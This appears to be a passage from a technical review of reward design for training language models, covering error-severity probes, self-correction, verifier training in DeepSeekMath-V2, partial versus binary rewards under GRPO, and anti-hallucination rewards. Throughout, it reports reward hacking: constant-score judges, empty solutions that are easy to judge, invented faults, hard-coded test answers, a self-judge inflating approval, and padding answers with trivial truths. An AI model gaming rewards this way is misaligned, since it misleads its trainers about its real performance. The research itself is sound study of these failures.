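On other tasks, a model's activations can also still contain the correct value when its answer is wrong. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the cases where the model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained a probe for what they call partial correctness, which predicts whether the program an agent is repairing fails fewer tests than it did at the start. Its AUROC is as high as 0.84, but the label is yes or no, so a program that goes from ten failed tests to nine counts the same as one that goes from ten to none. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) probes for how often the model succeeds at a question, which has many levels but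 doesn't measure how wrong the failed answers are. The probe in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) predicts whether each claim in a text is supported, and the share of claims predicted to be supported gives the text a graded score. Like FActScore, however, this score counts an invented criminal conviction and a wrong date equally.

Near misses may be the hardest errors to detect from a model's activations. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that the activations for right and wrong options were more alike on tests of logic and mathematics than on tests of scientific knowledge. One explanation it offers is that the wrong options in reasoning tests are often near misses, with wording and structure close to the right answer. However, the tests also differ in many other ways.

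A direct test of whether a probe measures the severity of errors would have to compare wrong answers to the same question. Hard questions probably lead to worse errors, so a probe could seem to measure severity when it was only detecting hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary right-or-wrong probes. Early in the model's reasoning, activations added little to a prediction that already accounted for the question's difficulty, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

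### Asking a model to check its own text

When a model is asked to check its work and misses an error, it may not know enough to see the error, or it may know enough but not use that knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by presenting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a false statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui inserts the statement into the model's own reply and lets the model continue from there. The blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

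blind spot = 1 − (success after an error in its own reply ÷ success after an error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. In the example with 1 + 1, the model explained the mistake when it came from the user, but ended its reply without comment when the mistake appeared to be its own.

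Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct these errors but rarely did so unprompted. Tsui attributes this to training data. In most of the ordinary chat datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of course, while typical examples in two datasets written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. The reasoning models tested showed little or no blind spot, and most leading models of 2026 are reasoning models.

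The design has two weaknesses. The gap may depend on whose turn it is as much as on who made the mistake, because a user's message calls for a reply and a finished answer doesn't. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these two explanations. Every item also contained an error, so the results don't show how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

The 64.5% is also a poor guide to how models handle their real mistakes, because the errors in the main test were not the models' own and many were trivial. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share that the models had the knowledge to catch. But about nine in ten of these errors went uncorrected even when presented as someone else's, which suggests that a lack of knowledge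 is the larger problem. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o's difficulty in ranking its own wrong answers came largely from the answers themselves.

### Scoring answers singly or in pairs

A model's judgement of its own work also depends on whether it sees one answer at a time or two. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), models wrote several solutions to each problem and then picked the best. In one version, the model scored each solution from 1 to 10 without seeing the others. In the other, it saw two solutions side by side and scored both. The program then ranked the solutions by their wins, giving a 9 to 2 win more weight than a 6 to 5 win, and used later comparisons to pair solutions with similar records.

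| Test | Model | Problems solved, scoring singly | Problems solved, comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (165 problems) | GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| CodeContests (165 problems) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite (300 problems) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |

On SWE-bench Lite, taking the first solution without any checking solved 26.3% of the problems, and scoring each solution on its own raised this by only two points. Comparing solutions in pairs can take more calls to the model, but it still did better when both methods used the same number. With 64 calls per problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the coding tests when it compared pairs and about 33% when it scored solutions one at a time.

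Scoring solutions one at a time often failed because the model gave too many of them the top mark. In one case, 12 of 16 solutions got 10 out of 10, and the one the program picked was too slow to pass the tests. In another, the only correct solution got an 8 and a wrong one got a 10. When the model compared two solutions side by side, it could identify what one did better than the other.

These results are about finding a right answer among wrong ones, and they don't show that comparing answers in pairs also helps with ranking two wrong answers. For that task, Yao and colleagues found little difference between scoring and comparing once ties are taken into account. Singh and colleagues excluded pairs of wrong answers when they trained a model to write and judge solutions at the same time. If the model is rewarded for judging such pairs correctly, it can learn to write empty solutions, because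 those are easy to judge.

Singh and colleagues also had to guard against a second shortcut, in which the judge gives every solution a score of 0.5. Suppose the truth is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, and the judge's reward is 1 minus the gap between its score and the truth. A judge that always gives 0.5 then always gets a reward of 0.5. They report that the model settled on this score, so they changed the rule to give no reward unless the score was within 0.2 of the truth. Even under the original rule, a judge with any skill could do better than 0.5. If it is 70% sure a solution is right, for example, scoring it 1 earns an average reward of 0.7. The model probably settled on 0.5 because it couldn't yet tell right solutions from wrong ones.

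### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade its own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough attempt to train a model to assess its own work. DeepSeek's model writes mathematical proofs, and its training uses graded rewards throughout.

The first step was to train a verifier. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them on three levels. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1. A proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. This is a coarse scale of severity, similar to the distinction between recoverable and fatal errors in the previous section. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score. Its reward depends on how close that score is to the mathematicians':

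reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

| Verifier's score | Experts' score 1 | Experts' score 0.5 | Experts' score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A verifier that calls a fatally flawed proof perfect earns nothing, but it earns half the full reward if it calls the proof slightly flawed. The middle score is therefore sometimes the best choice, even for a skilled verifier. If the verifier assigns a 40% probability to the proof being perfect, 20% to it being slightly flawed and 40% to it being fatally flawed, a score of 0.5 (slightly flawed) earns 0.6 on average, while a score of 0 or 1 earns 0.5. So this reward can favor the level to which the verifier assigns the lowest probability.

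Shao and colleagues were more concerned that the reward ignores the list of faults. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits the case n = 0. A verifier that gives it 0.5 but marks a valid division as an error still gets the full reward, so nothing in its training discourages it from inventing faults to justify a score.

To address this, Shao and colleagues added a second model, the **meta-verifier**, which checks whether the faults described in the verifier's analysis are real and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to match those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. If the meta-verifier gives the complaint about the division a 0, the verifier's reward falls from 1 to 0, even though its score for the proof was correct.

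With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. Since training had rewarded the verifier for analyses that the meta-verifier scored highly, some of the rise may come from learning what earns a high score. Mathematicians' grades of analyses from before and after the change would be stronger evidence on whether the verifier now reports fewer faults that don't exist.

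Shao and colleagues then trained a generator, the model that writes the proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. The generator could improve a proof when the verifier identified faults. But when asked to write and assess a proof in the same reply, it tended to rate the proof as correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof, then an analysis of the proof that ends with a score. If both are in the required format, the reward is:

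reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the self-analysis

The verifier supplies the proof score, and a meta-verification grade from 0 to 1 measures the quality of the self-analysis. If a proof is worth 0.5, and the generator scores it 0.5 and describes its faults correctly, the reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.62. If the generator scores the same proof as perfect, the factor for the accuracy of its score falls from 1 to 0.5, so the reward is at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. It would probably be lower, because an analysis that finds no faults in a faulty proof should get a low grade for quality, and a grade of 0 would reduce the reward to 0.38.

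The table shows the most that the generator can earn in each case.

| Proof score | Self-score 1 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

An accurate self-score earns the highest reward in every row, but a better proof adds more to the reward than an accurate self-score does. Even a perfect proof that the generator wrongly scores as worthless earns 0.76, while an accurately scored proof worth 0.5 earns 0.62. The generator therefore gains nothing by writing a flawed proof that is easy to assess. Its best strategy is to find and repair the faults before it finishes.

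"Honest" here means agreeing with the verifier, so if the verifier misses an error, the generator gets a higher reward for missing it too. The generator and verifier are also likely to miss similar errors, because Shao and colleagues built each generator from that round's verifier. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced the mathematicians with an automatic procedure. It ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults. They report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

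Much of the evaluation relied on the same verifier. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. But the team's own final verifier graded the proofs, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with it. The main test of self-assessment has the same weakness. On 31 harder problems, the generator wrote and revised 32 proofs of each and picked the one it scored highest. The verifier scored these picks well above the average proof. This shows that the generator can predict the verifier's scores, but not necessarily that it can recognise its own errors.

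Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for three contests. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results came from a very large search that started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 checks of each proof, so they provide little evidence of what a single self-check can do.

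Shao and colleagues write that the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs of problems it didn't fully solve, while its proofs of the solved problems passed all 64 checks. This is the most direct evidence that the model can recognise its own errors, but there were only four problems it didn't fully solve, out of 24 contest problems. They don't report how often the generator called a flawed proof correct before and after the new reward, which would show more clearly how much the training helped.

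## Whether a training reward should give partial credit

People who train language models disagree about whether the reward for a failed answer should depend on how badly it failed. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, gives half marks to a proof with minor errors. Partial credit gives a model something to learn from on tasks it can't yet complete, but it can also lead the model to keep producing half-correct answers. Which effect is larger depends partly on how the training method turns rewards into changes in the model.

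### What happens when every answer fails

Most of the experiments in this dispute use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It is the method from the first section that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. PPO, an older method, needs a second model to predict what reward to expect, and GRPO avoids that expense. Its full formula also takes into account how widely the rewards vary within the group, meaning all the answers that the model writes to one question:

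advantage = (answer's reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With four answers and a binary reward, the results look like this:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
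| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the last row, the formula divides zero by zero, and training software sets the advantages to 0. The model learns nothing from the group, although generating the answers took as much computing as usual.

Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, with a group of 16 answers to each. Early in training, nearly 45% of the groups contained no right answer, and about 35% still contained none at the end. These groups tend to come from the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn.

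A graded reward can distinguish between failed answers. Suppose four programs pass 0, 0, 3 and 6 of ten tests. A binary reward gives all of them 0. If the reward is the share of tests passed, their advantages are −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51, so training favors the program that came closest.

### Credit for the kind or amount of success

Early work on code graded failures by type. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a program earns +1 if it passes every test, −0.3 if it runs but fails a test, −0.6 if it crashes while running and −1 if it doesn't compile and so can't run. A program that passes nine out of ten tests earns the same −0.3 as one that passes none. A model can also improve on such a scale without writing more programs that work. In *CodeRL* (2022), a model trained with reinforcement learning made fewer compile errors but was more likely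 to write programs that crashed.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for following instructions. A language model turns each prompt into a checklist, an LLM judge marks each item yes or no, and the reward is the share of items marked yes. In one example, a response has to mention Paris, avoid the word "travel" and consist of three bullet points. A response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

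They used this reward to train Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and gpt-oss-120B was the judge. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with the exact rule-based checker instead raised it to 88.9%, so the checklists and judge produced about three quarters of the exact checker's gain.

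Partial credit may not be the main reason for this, because a checklist also makes the judge's task easier. When gpt-oss-20B, a smaller judge, gave one verdict per response, it accepted only 47.7% of the fully correct responses and rejected 66.2% of the others. When it judged single checklist items, it accepted 87.3% of the satisfied items and rejected 71.7% of the unsatisfied ones.

The table uses these rates to estimate how far each reward is from an ideal one that gives 1 for full success and 0 for anything else. The estimates are for a checklist of three items and assume that the judge's mistakes on different items are independent. The last two columns show the average squared distance from the ideal reward, so lower is better.

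| Requirements met | Ideal reward | Average checklist reward | Error of checklist reward | Error of single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The checklist is far better at recognising full success but worse than the single verdict on near misses, which it scores at 0.68 when they should get 0. Dash and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. They estimate that the distortion from partial credit was small enough to meet their condition in 81.5% of the samples they tested.

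A developer could also keep the checklist but drop partial credit, giving a reward of 1 only when the judge accepts every item. At the same rates, a fully correct response would pass 67% of the time and one that missed a single requirement 22% of the time. Both figures are better than those for the single verdict, which accepts 48% of correct responses and 34% of faulty ones.

Counting items equally causes a different problem when some matter more than others. Suppose a checklist for the paracetamol question has three items: the right daily limit, the gap between doses, and a warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol. The 7-gram answer from the first section satisfies the last two and earns 0.67. The bare answer "4 grams" satisfies only the first and earns 0.33, so training would favor the dangerous answer over the correct one.

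Weights can fix this. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics in which each criterion has its own weight, and harmful behavior has a negative one:

reward = total weight of the criteria that apply ÷ total of the positive weights

If the right limit is worth 6 points, the other two items are worth 2 each, and recommending more than the limit loses 8 points, then "4 grams" scores 0.6 and the 7-gram answer scores −0.4 after dividing by the 10 points available. Someone still has to choose the weights, as with the translation errors discussed earlier.

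### How partial credit can reinforce a failure

GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the mean for its group, so a wrong answer can have a positive advantage. Suppose correct answers receive positive rewards, and a group of four wrong answers receives −1, −1, −1 and −0.4. The mean is −0.85, and the last answer is 0.45 above it, so training will make that answer more likely even though it is wrong.

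Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. The last answer's final advantage is +1.73, the same as a right answer gets when the other three are wrong. A program that passes one of ten tests also gets +1.73 if the other three pass none. Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, it can give a slightly better failure the same advantage as a complete success.

Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, looked for this effect while training Qwen3-8B to judge which of two programs was correct. In a batch of 512 outputs from early in training, 18% were failures with a positive advantage. Their remedy, which they call Correctness Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), changes the baseline:

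baseline = the group's mean reward or the lowest reward that counts as correct, whichever is higher

If the threshold for a correct answer is 0, the four failures now have advantages of −1, −1, −1 and −0.4 before any scaling, so all four are penalized and the near miss is penalized least. Once the group's average rises above the threshold, the baseline rises with it, and acceptable answers that score below the average also get negative advantages.

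Changing the baseline may have less effect than this suggests, because making one answer less likely makes others more likely. Suppose a model gives a near miss 25% of the time, with a reward of −0.4, and a worse answer the other 75%, with a reward of −1. With a baseline of 0, training penalises both. But the worse answer comes up three times as often and has a larger penalty, so the near miss still becomes more likely. On average, its probability rises by the same amount as with a baseline of −0.85.

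In general, subtracting a fixed number from every reward before the division by the standard deviation doesn't change the average update, only how much the updates vary from one sample to the next. That variation can matter when a group has only eight answers, as it did here, and CoRPO's baseline isn't completely fixed. Still, ensuring that no failed answer has a positive advantage doesn't guarantee that failed answers become less common.

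The test results are inconclusive. Garg and Venkatesh gave each model 16 attempts at every item and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On pairs of programs that were both wrong, which the model hadn't seen in training, the score rose from 50.0% with GRPO to 56.0% with CoRPO. On pairs that were both right, it rose from 89.6% to 95.8%. The two groups had only 98 pairs in total, so each gain amounts to about three pairs. On the task the model had trained for, CoRPO did no better than GRPO when the correct program came second and about four points worse when it came first.

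### Learning only the easier half

Partial credit can also slow learning when some answers are fully correct. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a simplified model in which training pushes each answer up or down by its probability times its advantage (here, its reward minus the average reward). So a common answer with a small advantage can gain faster than a rare answer with a large one.

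Suppose a prompt sets two constraints, and the model meets both in 1% of its answers, only one in 30% and neither in 69%. The table compares a reward of 0.5 per constraint with a binary reward, treating all answers of the same type as one answer.

| Answer | Push with half credit | Push with binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both | 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = +0.008 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = +0.010 |
| Meets one | 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.16) = +0.102 | 0.30 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.003 |
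| Meets neither | 0.69 × (0 − 0.16) = −0.110 | 0.69 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.007 |

If an answer that meets one of two constraints gets half credit, training pushes the model about 12 times as strongly toward meeting one constraint as toward meeting both. A binary reward reinforces only the fully correct answer.

Shang and colleagues prove that if the best answer starts out rare enough, its probability keeps falling until the model almost always gives the mediocre answer. Learning then nearly stops, and the delay can be arbitrarily long. In GRPO, this would produce groups in which every answer earns 0.5. All the advantages in such a group would be zero, as they are when every answer earns 0.

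They tested the prediction by adding two constraints to ordinary prompts, such as starting the response with a verb, and training Qwen3-1.7B with each kind of reward. When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, training with half credit could teach it to meet only the easier one, while training with the binary reward taught it to meet both. When the model met the two constraints about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

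The result reversed in some cases where one constraint was much easier at the start. The model quickly learned both constraints with half credit but failed to learn with the binary reward. This may be because once the model always meets the easier constraint, every answer earns either 0.5 or 1, and these rewards have the same effect in GRPO as 0 and 1. In that case, half credit would do lasting damage only if the model had almost stopped meeting the harder constraint by the time it always met the easier one.

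The theory also suggests when to expect a reversal. The proof assumes that raising the probability of one answer has no direct effect on the others, but in a real model the probabilities of similar answers tend to rise together. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre answer needn't block the best one if the model represents the two similarly. If it represents them as opposites, the delay gets longer, and the model may never reach the best answer. For example, a program that handles every case but one is probably a step toward a correct program, but meeting a length limit may bring the model no closer to starting its response with a verb.

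### Why DeepCoder's developers refused partial credit

Agentica and Together AI used a binary reward to train DeepCoder-14B, an open model for programming, even though code seems well suited to partial credit because a program can pass some tests and fail others. A program earned a reward of 1 only if it passed all the tests used to check it. For problems with many tests, the team used the 15 most demanding. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, the team avoided partial rewards because they could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task.

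VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that the team wanted to stop the model from writing programs that just print memorised answers to public tests or handle only the simple cases. If two of ten tests are public, a program that prints their answers earns 0.2 when the reward is the share of tests passed, and 0 when the reward is binary. In a group of failures, 0.2 would be enough for a positive advantage, even though the program solves nothing.

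DeepCoder-14B, which was trained with a binary reward, scored 60.6% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, matching OpenAI's o3-mini from early 2025. This shows that a binary reward can work well on code, but not that partial credit would have done worse. The team trained the model on 24,000 problems filtered for validity and difficulty, and a binary reward is easier to use when the developer can choose problems that the model sometimes solves.

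### Weighting failures by confidence

Some researchers keep the grader's right-or-wrong verdict but use the model's confidence to separate the failures. Feng and colleagues give each wrong answer a small penalty that grows with its average token probability, so confident mistakes cost more. In a group with no right answers, the reward is:

reward = −(1 ÷ number of answers) × p ÷ (2 × highest p in the group − p)

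Here p is the typical probability per token. The method subtracts the group's mean as usual but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also multiplies the effect of these groups by 0.25, because confidence is a weaker signal than a verdict.

In *Know What You Know*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule. If every answer in a group is wrong, each gets an advantage of −1, and the method then reduces the penalty for answers that are less certain than the group's average. The table shows both rules applied to the same four wrong answers, leaving out the factor of 0.25 and assuming that no other limits in Zhao and colleagues' method apply.

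| Probability per token | Feng and colleagues: reward | Feng and colleagues: advantage | Zhao and colleagues: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.250 | −0.066 | −1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.200 | −0.016 | −1.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.159 | +0.024 | −0.84 |
| 0.6 | −0.125 | +0.059 | −0.59 |

Feng and colleagues' rule gives the two least confident answers positive advantages although they are wrong. Garg and Venkatesh object to this effect, and here the reinforced answers needn't even be closer to the truth than the others. Feng and colleagues see the rule as a way to make the model explore, because it moves probability away from mistakes that the model keeps making. Zhao and colleagues' rule discourages all four answers.

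Neither rule measures how wrong an answer is, so a confident "4.1 grams" would get a larger penalty than a hesitant "7 grams". But both rules do target confident, repeated mistakes, which were among the hardest to recognise from a model's activations in the previous section.

Feng and colleagues' results are positive but modest. They trained each model twice with their rule and twice with ordinary GRPO, and tested it on a standard set of mathematics problems called MATH:

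| Model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% → 56.6% | 72.7% → 75.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 67.1% → 68.6% | 82.7% → 84.4% |

The second column matters because a method that only made the model more likely to give answers it could already find would raise the first column and leave the second unchanged. The gains were larger on the hardest problems, which is consistent with the all-failed groups now being useful. Feng and colleagues report that the change to those groups alone brought strong improvements.

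### When the grader makes mistakes

Both kinds of reward depend on the grader, but some grading mistakes don't affect GRPO. If a judge scores every answer to a question 0.2 too high, the group's mean rises by the same amount and the error cancels out. Mistakes matter when they change the answers' scores relative to one another. Shang and colleagues add that a wrong reward does little harm if the model almost never writes that answer, or if the reward stays below the group's average. It does harm when a poor but common answer gets a middling score, because training can then stall on that answer.

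This may be why Plesner and colleagues found that cheap graders often work well. They trained small Qwen3 models with rewards from up to 12 different graders, then had three leading models score the results. Training with rewards from Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best grader in each setting. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with Gemma cost about $0.45, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three leading models. But none of those three supplied rewards for training, so the comparison doesn't show whether their rewards would have produced better models.

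A grader's agreement with the reference models was an imperfect guide to how well a model trained with it would score. Gpt-oss-20B agreed with the reference models more often than Grok 4.20 did on a mixed set of medical tasks, but the model trained with gpt-oss-20B scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. The agreement measure weighted every criterion equally and didn't test whether a grader correctly ranked answers to the same question, which is what GRPO uses.

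Training with a very poor grader sometimes made a model worse. The smallest Qwen3 model finished well below its starting score when graded by LFM2 24B, which had the lowest agreement with the reference models among the graders that Plesner and colleagues discuss in detail. Qwen3-8B also got worse when it graded its own answers, although its agreement with the reference models was fairly high.

When Dash and colleagues used one model both to write responses and to judge them against checklists, the model could raise its reward by saying yes more often. A binary reward wouldn't remove that incentive. Over 400 training steps, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. Extra training on correctly labelled judgements and a penalty for approving failed responses prevented the collapse, but the best score was 77.0%, compared with 85.0% with a separate judge.

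A binary reward is also vulnerable when the grader is separate from the model. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study graders that sometimes accept wrong answers, such as code tests that leave out some cases. Suppose the grader accepts 40% of a model's answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 36% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 50% but 30% of the accepted answers are now wrong, the reward goes up even though the share of correct answers falls to 35%.

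Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can detect this from the training records alone, because the records would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. The developer has to check some accepted answers by other means. In the paper's experiments, which included a language model, using such checks to correct the training led to fewer accepted errors and more correct answers.

Partial credit gives these mistakes more ways to affect the reward. A faulty program has to pass every test to earn a binary reward, but it can earn partial credit by exploiting one weak test. The advantage of a binary reward is smaller when the grader often rejects correct answers, because a rejected answer receives no reward at all. In Dash and colleagues' data, the single verdict rejected about half of the fully correct responses.

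### Choosing between them

A developer can estimate how well a binary reward would work by measuring how often the model succeeds before training. The chance that a group of 16 contains at least one right answer depends heavily on that rate:

| Success rate per answer | Groups of 16 with at least one right answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

At a success rate of 5% or 10%, a binary reward is the safer default because it produces a signal often enough, especially if half-correct answers are much more common than correct ones. At 0.1%, almost every group is wasted, and the developer needs easier problems, many more answers per question or a way to distinguish between failed answers. Partial credit is then worth trying if partial success leads toward full success. The steps of a single calculation probably meet this condition better than unrelated formatting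 rules. Factual claims in a long answer are a harder case, because an answer can gain true claims without losing its false ones.

One version of Dash and colleagues' reward takes an intermediate approach, giving 1 for full success and multiplying the score of any incomplete response by a constant. With a constant of 0.2, a response that meets two of three requirements earns 0.13 instead of 0.67. GRPO compares responses within a group, so this response falls further behind any full success in its group, which still earns 1. In a group of failures, the constant makes no difference because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels it. The best failure still gets a large positive advantage, so a developer who wants to limit that effect has to change the advantage formula as well as the reward.

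## Rewards against hallucination: all-or-nothing, graded and weighted

On factual questions, a model can avoid an error by saying "I don't know". A binary reward gives that reply zero, the same as a wrong answer, so the model scores better on average by guessing, even when the guess is unlikely to be right. To discourage hallucination, a reward has to score errors lower than declining to answer. It also has to handle long answers that mix true and false claims.

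### When "I don't know" is the better answer

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × c

Declining scores 0, so answering pays only if this is above 0, which means:

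p > c ÷ (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If some errors are penalized more than others, c becomes the average penalty for the wrong answers the model might give. Suppose the penalty is 1/3 for a slightly wrong paracetamol dose and 9 for a dangerous one. If one in ten of the model's possible errors is dangerous, the average penalty is 1.2 and the threshold is 55%. If half of them are dangerous, the average penalty is 4.67 and the threshold is 82%. A model that is 70% sure should answer in the first case and decline in the second.

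The same penalty for every error would make the model too cautious on harmless questions and not cautious enough on dangerous ones. But penalties that depend on severity require a grader that can judge severity, and the LLM judges described in earlier sections were often poor at this.

*TruthRL*, a training method from 2025, uses the simplest version of the rule. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, so the threshold for answering is 50% confidence. Because "I don't know" earns more than a wrong answer, GRPO can also learn from a group that contains both but no right answer. In a group of three wrong answers and one "I don't know", the "I don't know" has an advantage of +1.73.

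OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, also considers confidence. Its first version, from May 2024, ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This is more detailed than the three-part summary by Kalai and colleagues in the first section, but it still ignores how wrong an answer is, so a confident "4.1 grams" ranks below a hedged "7 grams".

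The ranking doesn't assign points, but any points that follow its order make hedging useful. Suppose a right answer scores 1 if plain and 0.8 if hedged, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1 if hedged and −2 if plain. The model should then decline if its chance of being right is below 56%, hedge between 56% and 83%, and answer plainly if it is higher.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much harsher rule, with a reward of 1 for a right answer or "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that declined every question would always get the full reward. A second term in the training, the KL penalty, discourages this by lowering the score when the model moves away from its original behavior, and the original model rarely declined.

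They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The shares of right answers below are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
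| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the drop in wrong answers as 44.4% on PopQA and 21.7% on GPQA, but these figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

The trained model gave slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. Under the scoring rule above, this raises the score on PopQA if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.05 points, and on GPQA if it is more than about 0.21. On a test that counts only right answers, the trained model would score lower. It still answered far too readily for high-stakes use. With a penalty of 3 points per error, its total score would be below zero on both tests, so declining every question would score higher.

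When Chen and colleagues told the model to always give its best guess, it was as accurate as before training, so training hadn't erased the answers it now withheld.

### Padding a long answer with trivial truths

For long answers, an obvious graded reward is the share of claims that are true. Several teams have trained models using VeriScore, which is similar to FActScore, or a closely related measure as the reward.

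As the first section noted, a model can improve such shares by padding its answers. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten trivial truths, such as "paracetamol is a medicine", halves the share of false claims from 20% to 10%, and training would reward the model for it.

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, call this dilution, and tried to prevent it while training a medical model for the Chinese company Baichuan. They also wanted to avoid the opposite problem, in which a model avoids penalties by saying very little. Their method first merges claims that mean nearly the same thing, so repeating one truth ten times doesn't help. It then gives each remaining claim a weight:

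penalty = weight of claims that are refuted or uncertain ÷ weight of all claims

If the ten original claims each have a weight of 0.9 and the ten trivial ones 0.3, the padding reduces the penalty from 20% to 15% rather than to 10%.

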